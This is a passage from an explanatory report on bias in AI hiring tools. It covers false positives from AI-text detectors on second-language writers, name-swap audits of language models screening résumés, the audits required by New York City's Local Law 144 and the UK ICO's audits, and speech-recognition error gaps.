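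Many jobs fall in between. A nurse must explain a dose clearly but doesn't need to use articles perfectly, and a call-centre agent needs good spoken English more than good written English. For these jobs, the score should reflect the kind of English the job requires, not how much the applicant sounds like a native speaker. US law has its own tests for when an employer may insist on fluency or object to an accent.

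Rao and colleagues' interviews weren't for a particular job, so even if we could measure the Indian speakers' English perfectly, we couldn't tell whether their lower scores were errors. The article test is easier to judge because it concerned software engineers. The researchers sorted the questions into ten categories, such as problem solving, initiative and time management, and only one was verbal communication. A missing article might fairly affect the score for that category, but it is irrelevant to how well someone manages their time.

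An employer can make the distinction by scoring English separately and giving it a weight that suits the job. A single "hireability" score makes that impossible, because nobody can see how much of it comes from language.

If an AI-text detector flags an applicant's own writing as AI-generated, the result is a false positive whether the job is in a warehouse or a newsroom, because the detector is meant to identify only who wrote the text.

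### Why plain English can look machine-made

Many early detectors relied on predictability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and when it writes, it mostly chooses words that it considers likely. A detector can run the process in reverse: it feeds a finished text to a language model and checks how likely each word was. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, define the measure as

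entropy = −average of ln(probability of each word given the words before it)

and perplexity as *e* raised to the entropy. (Strictly, the calculation uses tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A perplexity of 12 means that the next word was, on average, as hard to guess as a choice among 12 equally likely words. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, so the simplest detectors flag anything below a threshold.

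Second-language writers can produce text predictable enough for a detector to flag as AI-written, because they often have a smaller vocabulary and stick to phrases they know are correct. Cover letters probably make this worse for everyone. After "Thank you for your time and", almost any model will predict "consideration", and applicants write it because it is polite.

A simple vocabulary makes writing look more machine-like, but errors have the opposite effect. Al Ali and colleagues found that misspelling a word made it less predictable and raised the entropy. Whether second-language writing looks more or less machine-like therefore depends on which effect is stronger. In the English essays they measured, average entropy was 2.50 for second-language writers and 2.99 for native speakers, equivalent to perplexities of about 12 and 20. In Czech, whose complex word endings give learners many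 more chances to make a mistake, the order was reversed, at 3.48 for learners and 3.19 for native speakers. This suggests that second-language writers who correct every mistake but keep a simple vocabulary may look the most machine-like.

### The 2023 result and what has changed since

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. As Al Ali and colleagues recount, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of the American essays. About a fifth of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors.

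The researchers then had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary, an experiment that *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays as AI-written after ChatGPT gave them richer, more native-sounding vocabulary, and far more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. This is strong evidence that word choice caused much of the gap. Comparing the two groups couldn't establish that by itself, because test answers by Chinese students and schoolwork by American 13-year-olds differ in many ways.

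Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison with Plagramme, a commercial detector, as it worked in 2025. They also tried it on Czech essays.

| Texts | Detector | Second-language writers wrongly flagged | Native writers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English essays | Seven detectors in 2023, average | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| The same English essays | Plagramme | 23.1% | 0% |
| Czech essays by intermediate learners and schoolchildren | Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% |
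| Czech essays by advanced learners and older pupils | Plagramme | 0% | 3.5% |

The Czech differences were small enough to be chance, and the last row is based on only 29 essays per group. The English result is better than in 2023 but still bad. The detector wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written and none of the Americans'. Perplexity no longer seems to be the reason, because Plagramme's scores had practically no correlation with it. Al Ali and colleagues didn't identify the cause.

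The strongest evidence that a current detector can treat second-language writers fairly comes from Isley and colleagues. They had 7,462 applications to the master's programme from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so practically every essay from the first three years was written by a human, and any flag on it was a false positive. GPTZero gave a high-confidence "AI written" verdict to between 0.1% and 0.3% of those essays, depending on the year. Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 0.1% or less. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that the false-positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests.

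The study doesn't report rates for each group, but its totals limit how large a gap could be. An applicant with five essays has five chances of a false flag, and on average GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants. About half the applicants came from international institutions. If every false flag had fallen on them, about 1.6% of them would have been affected. About a fifth of all applicants submitted English test scores, and the same worst case for them would be just under 4%. Both figures assume that the groups made up similar shares of applicants in the early years. GPTZero flagged only a few dozen people, so a doubled rate for one group could easily have gone unnoticed, but a rate close to 61% could not.

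These applicants wrote better English than most second-language job seekers, since they were applying to a competitive programme that required test scores. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" verdicts, meaning text that seemed partly human and partly AI, Pangram flagged between 6% and 12% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants. An employer that rejects applicants for "mixed" verdicts would wrongly reject many people.

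### Résumés, short answers and free detectors

Two other tests found low error rates but didn't separate writers by first language. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) included 192 human résumés from before 2020. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of them, and a third commercial detector, Originality.ai, flagged about 0.1%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on 495 passages by well-known bloggers, short-fiction authors and scientists. GPTZero and Pangram again made no mistakes, while Originality.ai flagged 19 passages, 16 of them fiction. Professional writers are unlikely to have a limited vocabulary, so the second test provides little evidence about applicants who struggle with English.

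Short texts carry a higher risk of false positives. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of product reviews, which averaged about 80 words, compared with 0.5% of novel excerpts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin, which sells detectors to universities, reported a significant difference in false positive rates between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Turnitin recommends a minimum of 300 words, but employers would often be checking application answers shorter than that.

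The choice of detector matters even more. On the same résumés, a free classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, flagged 69%. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of them. The collection included more than 22,000 application essays. For the roughly 105,000 manuscripts from before 2023, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that scores how highly a language model ranks each word. Four detectors stayed below 1%, and six exceeded 88%.

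Some of the highest false positive rates may be due more to the threshold than to the detectors, because Park and colleagues converted every output to a common scale and applied a fixed threshold. They also had no manuscripts by native speakers, so their results can't show whether second-language writers fared worse than others. A detector that flags everyone is useless, but it isn't biased against one group. The results do show that an employer who downloads a free detector and trusts its output could accuse almost every honest applicant of using AI.

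Park and colleagues mainly asked what happens when a professional editor corrects a manuscript. After editing, the false positive rate of the detector MAGE fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The editing company forbids its editors to use AI for rewriting, so in both cases the author and the content stayed the same. An applicant who pays someone to fix their English can't know whether this will make a false accusation more or less likely.

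### Correct flags can also fall unequally

A detector with no false positives at all could still reject far more second-language applicants, because they use AI more. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants in Isley and colleagues' data and from 38.6% of domestic ones. The pre-ChatGPT results suggest that nearly all of these flags were correct. If the programme had rejected everyone with a flag, the impact ratio would have been

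(100 − 69.3) ÷ (100 − 38.6) = 0.50

which is far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. The programme had banned AI writing, so it could have defended those rejections as enforcement of a clear rule. Many employers have no such rule. According to Pangram's *Why Recruiters Need AI Detection*, a Greenhouse report found that only 14% of US employers had clear policies on AI in applications.

If an employer has no rule on AI use, it isn't clear what a correct flag proves. GPTZero's "AI written" label covers text that a person wrote and an AI then rewrote. Someone who drafts a cover letter in imperfect English and asks a chatbot to fix it may therefore get the same label as someone who pastes in a letter generated from a one-line request. The first applicant's letter still describes their own experience and reasons for applying. If the job doesn't require polished writing, it's hard to see what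 the employer gains by rejecting that applicant.

Second-language applicants also have more to gain from using AI to correct their English. Isley and colleagues found that, between 2020 and 2025, the grammar, style and clarity of international applicants' essays improved about twice as much as those of domestic applicants' essays, after adjusting for differences between the applicants. Second-language applicants can either leave errors in and lose marks for grammar, or remove them with AI and risk being flagged by a detector.

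### Whether employers use detectors

Detector companies want employers as customers. Pangram markets its product to recruiters for checking résumés and cover letters, and claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. But marketing isn't evidence that employers have bought the product, and there is no reliable count of how many run detectors on applications. The Greenhouse survey on rejections of suspected fakes didn't distinguish rejections based on software from those based on guesswork.

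Readers' guesses about AI use are probably a bigger danger than detectors. The admissions office in Isley and colleagues' study used no detector, yet in 2023 and 2024 each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, compared with similar applicants. In the rating experiment, the admissions officers also judged whether each essay was AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have ranked the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays they leaned towards calling AI. The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had actually written them.

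Half of the essays in that experiment were AI-written. If fewer had been, a larger share of the officers' suspicions would have been wrong. Isley and colleagues don't report whether the officers wrongly suspected international applicants more often, so we can't tell whether human readers make the same mistake that detectors made in 2023. But a suspicious recruiter is currently a greater risk than GPTZero or Pangram to an applicant whose own writing sounds like a chatbot's.

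## Résumé audits that change the name

The experiments on dialect, hedging and missing articles changed how an applicant writes or speaks. Most audits of hiring models keep the wording the same and change the name on the résumé. Researchers ran correspondence audits of this kind on human decision-makers for about fifty years before trying them on language models.

In the best-known résumé audit of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names got a callback about 9.7% of the time and those with distinctively Black names about 6.5%, an impact ratio of 0.67. In *Systemic Discrimination among Large US Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies.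 A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points.

### Name bias in embedding models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, audited three embedding models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. They took more than 500 public résumés from nine occupations and added first names associated with Black or White men or women. Every résumé got the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. They checked whether each group's names appeared equally often among the top-ranked résumés.

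The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%, with no significant difference in the rest. They favoured women's names in 11.1% of tests. Black men's names did worst, and in some comparisons the models preferred the other group's names in every test.

These percentages are shares of tests, and a test counted as favouring White names if the difference was too large to put down to chance. The 85.1% figure therefore shows that the bias was widespread, but not how many Black applicants would lose an interview because of it. The results also depended heavily on the choice of names. White-associated names tend to appear more often in the text that models learn from, and changing how the two sets were matched for frequency could reverse which race the models favoured in most tests. Part of the preference may therefore have been for familiar names,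 though that would still disadvantage an applicant with a rarer name such as Latisha.

All three models were built on Mistral-7B, which came out in 2023. The result is still the most alarming in this literature, but it comes from old models doing one task.

### The gap in newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the design of Kline, Rose and Walters, replacing employers with language models. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US. The two applicants in a pair had the same age, gender, education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen models played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

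Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer don't contribute to the gap, so it comes down to

gap = (pairs where only the White applicant passed − pairs where only the Black applicant passed) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, this gives

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues say that this exceeds the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. It equals the 2.1 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found overall.

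None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Gender followed a similar pattern, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men and ten of the twelve later models tested favouring women. The table shows half of the models, with gaps in percentage points and pass rates from the race test.

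| Model | Release | Applicants passed | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
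| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Most of these gaps are small in practice. Even the largest race gap, for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The exception is the gender gap for Claude 3 Haiku, which passed about 22% of men and 28% of women. That ratio of 0.79 is just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

A name can also affect individual decisions without producing a gap between groups. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, showed no significant race gap, but in 12% of pairs it passed one applicant and rejected the other, favoring each race about equally often. Since it passed only 13% of applicants, nearly half of those it passed had a counterpart with the same résumé but a different name whom it rejected. Some of these differences may be random, because models can answer the same question differently even at their most predictable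 setting.

### Why the audits disagree

The evidence for a reversal between model generations comes from a single older model, GPT-3.5, and another audit found the opposite for that model. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed the name, pronouns and title to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated each version from 1 to 5. In general, the models rated women above men and minority candidates above White ones, and GPT-3.5's gaps were about average among the eight models.

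Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, which summarises an extension of the study to 11 models, describes the gaps as often just a few percentage points. The gaps persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, left out the interview transcripts, or replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

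GPT-3.5 favoured White names in one study and minority names in the other. OpenAI released several versions of the model, which might explain some of the difference, but the tasks also had little in common. Gao and colleagues supplied a short profile and the job posting's company, title, location and date, but no description of the duties. Gaebler and colleagues supplied the job requirements, a full résumé and an interview transcript, and asked for a written summary before the scores. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

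Averaging over both genders can also hide a racial penalty, because a model that favours Black women and penalises Black men may have an overall race gap close to zero. An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and other models score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. Each model was run once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, average estimates were higher for the male versions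 than the female ones, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

GPT-4o-mini appears in both this study and that of Gao and colleagues. It passed women more often for a phone interview, but in the role of an ordinary recruiter it estimated men's salaries $899 higher. A follow-up experiment by Keita and colleagues on 300 résumés largely explains the contradiction. They varied the name line separately from descriptive phrases such as "technical lead" for one candidate and "people manager" for another. A male name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini's salary estimate, but the male-coded phrases raised it by about 1%. In the three other models tested, the male name line alone raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5%. An employer might reasonably expect a technical lead to earn more, so only the effect of the name line is clearly a response to gender.

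Race gaps in the same study varied by model. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. The strength of the cue may partly explain this. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the groups, the models' answers were correct almost every time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the time for the White versions, where most of the other answers were that the group couldn't be determined. The study's comparisons between "Black" and "White" therefore often set a résumé whose group the model could identify against one whose group it couldn't.

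The wording of the job ad can also change the gap. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) explicitly stated each candidate's race and asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited the candidate. With ads that promised equal opportunity and welcomed under-represented groups, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and White candidates 7.16. With ads that asked for things like a "seamless cultural fit", the averages were 6.25 and 6.16. Black candidates therefore lost almost all of their lead but did not fall behind White candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for non-White candidates because their scores fell further.

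Other attempts to provoke bias have had different results. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic context to a prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, and that simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent the gaps. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, tried weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and culture-fit language, but the gaps by race and gender stayed very small. The only open-weight model of the three did react to a few explicit signals of minority status, which again suggests that the strength of the cue matters.

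Together, these studies suggest that names now have a small effect on average in most newer models, and that when a name does affect who advances, it more often favours women and minority applicants. The exceptions are large enough that an employer can't assume these patterns hold for its own model, prompt and job ad.

### Whether the models can judge qualifications

A small difference in scores between names is reassuring only if the model is assessing the résumés, since giving everyone the same score would also produce no difference.

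In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested 13 free versions of eight chatbots with three résumés, for a finance director, an HR manager and a fraud executive. Changing the name made no difference to Grok 3's average scores for the finance and HR résumés. Webster then removed the names and had the chatbots score each résumé for the other two jobs as well. For the HR job, Grok 3 scored all three résumés almost the same, giving the HR and fraud résumés 92 each and the finance résumé 89. GPT-4o gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24.

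Webster measured how well each model told relevant experience from irrelevant experience by the share of the variation in scores that depended on whether the résumé matched the job. That share ranged from 0.79 for GPT-4o to zero for Grok 3. Grok 3 did respond to some differences in quality, since it scored the three résumés differently when each was paired with its own job. But it couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant, so its equal treatment of names is weak evidence of fairness.

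The same study found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the weakest résumé 8 to 24 points lower when it had any name than when the name was redacted. The drop was 21 points with White men's names. Comparing Black and White names would mostly miss this problem. An employer that redacted only some applicants' names would put the others at a serious disadvantage.

To test the models' competence, Roy and colleagues took a résumé that met every requirement for one of 14 jobs, deleted the evidence for three required qualifications, and checked whether each model's verdict got worse.

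| Model | Jobs where yes/no verdicts got worse | Jobs where 0–100 scores got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% |

The models usually gave lower scores to résumés with missing qualifications, but often not low enough to change a yes to a no. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. When asked directly about each qualification, MiniMax-M3 identified only 26% of the deletions, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In head-to-head comparisons, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it appeared first.

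This affects how to read the results of Gao and colleagues, who asked only for yes or no. If a yes/no verdict can stay the same when a résumé loses three required qualifications, it can also stay the same when a name changes the score. Their 24,024 pairs partly make up for this, because among that many, a small shift in score will change the verdict for at least a few borderline applicants. Still, they didn't check how their models responded to better and worse candidates, and they gave the models no job description to judge candidates by.

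Roy and colleagues' main conclusion is that the models had little or no name bias. In a test of US names, three of the four models showed no significant differences in scores, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with names associated with Hispanic men and 85 with names associated with South Asian women. Its yes/no verdicts were the least sensitive to qualifications, so an audit of those verdicts alone could easily have missed these differences.

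Poor judgement of résumés doesn't explain every finding of little or no bias. *Minimal But Conditional* included a positive control, a test where a difference is known to exist. It gave the models résumés of different quality and confirmed that they distinguished between them. The same models showed very small gaps by race and gender, so at least some current models can identify a better candidate and largely ignore the name. Wilson and Caliskan made a similar check in 2024 and found that their embedding models placed résumés closer to job descriptions from the same occupation than to others. Those models could identify relevant experience but were still biased.

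### The same words under every name

A name is an open cue, and developers can train a model to respond to it differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that such training explains the reversal they found, and the Wharton summary raises the possibility of overcorrection, but neither study examined the training. Even if they are right, the dialect experiments give reason to doubt that such training would also remove prejudice against AAE.

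A name audit can't detect that prejudice, so finding no difference between names doesn't rule it out. In Gaebler and colleagues' study, for example, the Black-named and White-named versions of a candidate shared one interview transcript, so any penalty for the transcript's grammar would have lowered both scores equally.

The study also shows that a name gap and a gap between real applicants can favor different groups. GPT-3.5 rated the same application higher when it carried a minority name. But when Gaebler and colleagues compared the real Black, Hispanic and White applicants, counting a rating of 4 or more as a pass, the White applicants passed more often. The estimates were imprecise, and the White applicants may have been better qualified or more experienced. Names can't fully explain the gap in pass rates, because removing names and pronouns made little difference to those rates. The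 models could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender from what remained.

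## Records of hiring systems in use

Name-swapping audits test a model on inputs that researchers chose, so they can't show which applicants a system in use turns away. Employers rarely release the records that would show this. A New York City law led to the largest public collection of such records.

### What Local Law 144 measures

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, states in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law applies to jobs based at an office in the city. The law covers screening as well as the final choice.

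New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet that test: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached. The law would cover a classifier that automatically rejects applicants over a flagged post, but probably not an AI-text detector whose score a recruiter treats as one of several considerations. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool.

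For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no threshold for passing the audit and doesn't require employers to act on bad results, though discrimination law still applies.

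The audits don't have to cover dialect, accent or first language. They also don't measure error rates, because nobody has to check whether rejected applicants were suitable. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls them disparate impact audits instead of bias audits because they measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

A penalty for AAE could still show up as a lower selection rate for Black applicants. A penalty for second-language English is easier to miss, because every racial category mixes native speakers and learners. Suppose a tool passes 50% of native speakers and 25% of second-language speakers, and 30% of Hispanic applicants are second-language speakers. Their overall selection rate is

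0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 42.5%

If the highest-scoring group consists entirely of native speakers, the impact ratio is 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The audit does not calculate the ratio between second-language and native speakers, which is 0.50.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed with theoretical examples and real recruitment data that comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can underestimate bias. For example, if two groups each have 1,000 applicants and 500 in each group score above the median, the audit ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them come from one group and 60 from the other, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

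### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues found only 13 distinct audit reports. These contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation. The team's collection had 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

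The two results are closer than they look. Wright and colleagues' reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so many reports will contain a low ratio even if only 4% of ratios are low. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had less than four fifths of the White group's rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

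Missing data make these ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones. If all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would lie between two limits:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) and (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

If 50 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected, and the backgrounds of another 100 applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. When Gerchick and colleagues applied limits calculated this way to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

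Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law permits test data when there are too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. One of these audits used scores from a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither could show how the tool treats people.

Even an audit that uses real records may rely mostly on data from other companies. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, including those that use it for different jobs. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to have posted results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a video-interview company. An applicant to one of these firms couldn't tell how much of the data came from that firm.

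In the pymetrics records, pooling positions hid adverse impact on Asian applicants as well as Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications. Grouping positions by occupation concealed nearly all of this, and the gaps for Black and Asian applicants remained visible only in architecture and engineering. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-recommended group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham (2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*) that a model could favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and the averages would look balanced.

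### How the city enforces the law

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They can't say how many of the rest broke the law, because a company that considers its tool exempt would not publish an audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the first two years of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. The city had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test complaints about hiring tools by phone to the city's 311 line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint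 to the employer accused of breaking the law.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the city received very few complaints. This is weak evidence that applicants were treated well, because the city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and someone rejected because of their dialect or accent will seldom know either. The 32 companies are also a favourable sample, since all of them had at least published something.

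DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement. But there is independent reason to expect stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at the department, whose commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early focus.

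Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still omit language. Some newer laws don't require audits. Connecticut's, for example, relies on notices to applicants, starting in October 2027.

### The UK regulator's audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's ICO audited developers and providers of recruitment software that had agreed to take part. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools* reports 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, and lists a lack of accuracy testing among the weaknesses. The ICO (2024) says the companies accepted every recommendation at least in part.

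The lack of accuracy testing means a company can't know whether false positives are more common for some applicants. Some tools also inferred gender and ethnicity from applicants' names, according to BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024). A vendor might do this to monitor its tool for bias, but guesses from names are unreliable, and New York prohibits inferred categories in its audits.

These audits covered data protection, so the ICO didn't publish selection rates or false positive rates by group. Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes that the audits also excluded generative AI. They therefore provide no evidence about LLMs that read cover letters or score interview answers.

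The ICO concluded in a 2026 report that many employers were probably making recruitment decisions without meaningful human involvement. By the end of March 2026, 16 companies had acted on its recommendations, and the ICO had ordered some employers to fix their practices, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026). These findings don't show how common false positives are.

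### LLMs and a production model on real résumés

Anzenberg and colleagues' comparison of LLMs with Eightfold's model, Match Score, is the closest thing to a public record of LLMs scoring real applicants. It used about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Match Score was in live use, but the LLMs scored the résumés afterwards, and their scores were not used in hiring decisions.

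The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. This chance was 85% for Match Score and 77% for the best LLMs. They then treated candidates as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. Because many candidates had the same score, this rule usually selected more than half of all candidates.

| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
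|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Native American | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |

Match Score's lowest impact ratio between racial groups was 0.96. The nine LLMs' lowest ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and only DeepSeek R1's exceeded 0.8. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that employers shouldn't use off-the-shelf LLMs for hiring without extensive safeguards.

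The low ratios come mostly from high scores for Asian candidates and low scores for small groups. Black candidates passed almost as often as White candidates, with a ratio of 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.77 for Native American candidates, has a margin of error of 0.07, so the true ratio could be above 0.8.

The models weren't given the candidates' names, so the gaps arose from the rest of the résumé. Anzenberg and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up language cues associated with race, but they didn't test this, and differences in qualifications could produce the same gaps. Qualifications alone are less likely to explain why GPT-4o passed Hispanic candidates more often than White ones while Llama did the reverse, since both models received the same résumés.

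All four researchers work for Eightfold, which sells the model that performed best. That model's advantage in accuracy may be partly circular, because some of the employers whose decisions defined success may have seen the Match Score first. The study still shows that a model can have almost equal selection rates and predict employers' choices well. It recorded only race and gender, so it can't show how either kind of model treats second-language writers.

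### Speech recognition in automated interviews

Automated interviews can also go wrong at the transcription stage. Researchers measure these mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words dropped + words added) ÷ words spoken

In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap persisted when speakers from both groups said identical short phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary can't fully explain it. The systems also transcribed the Black speakers' pronunciation less accurately.

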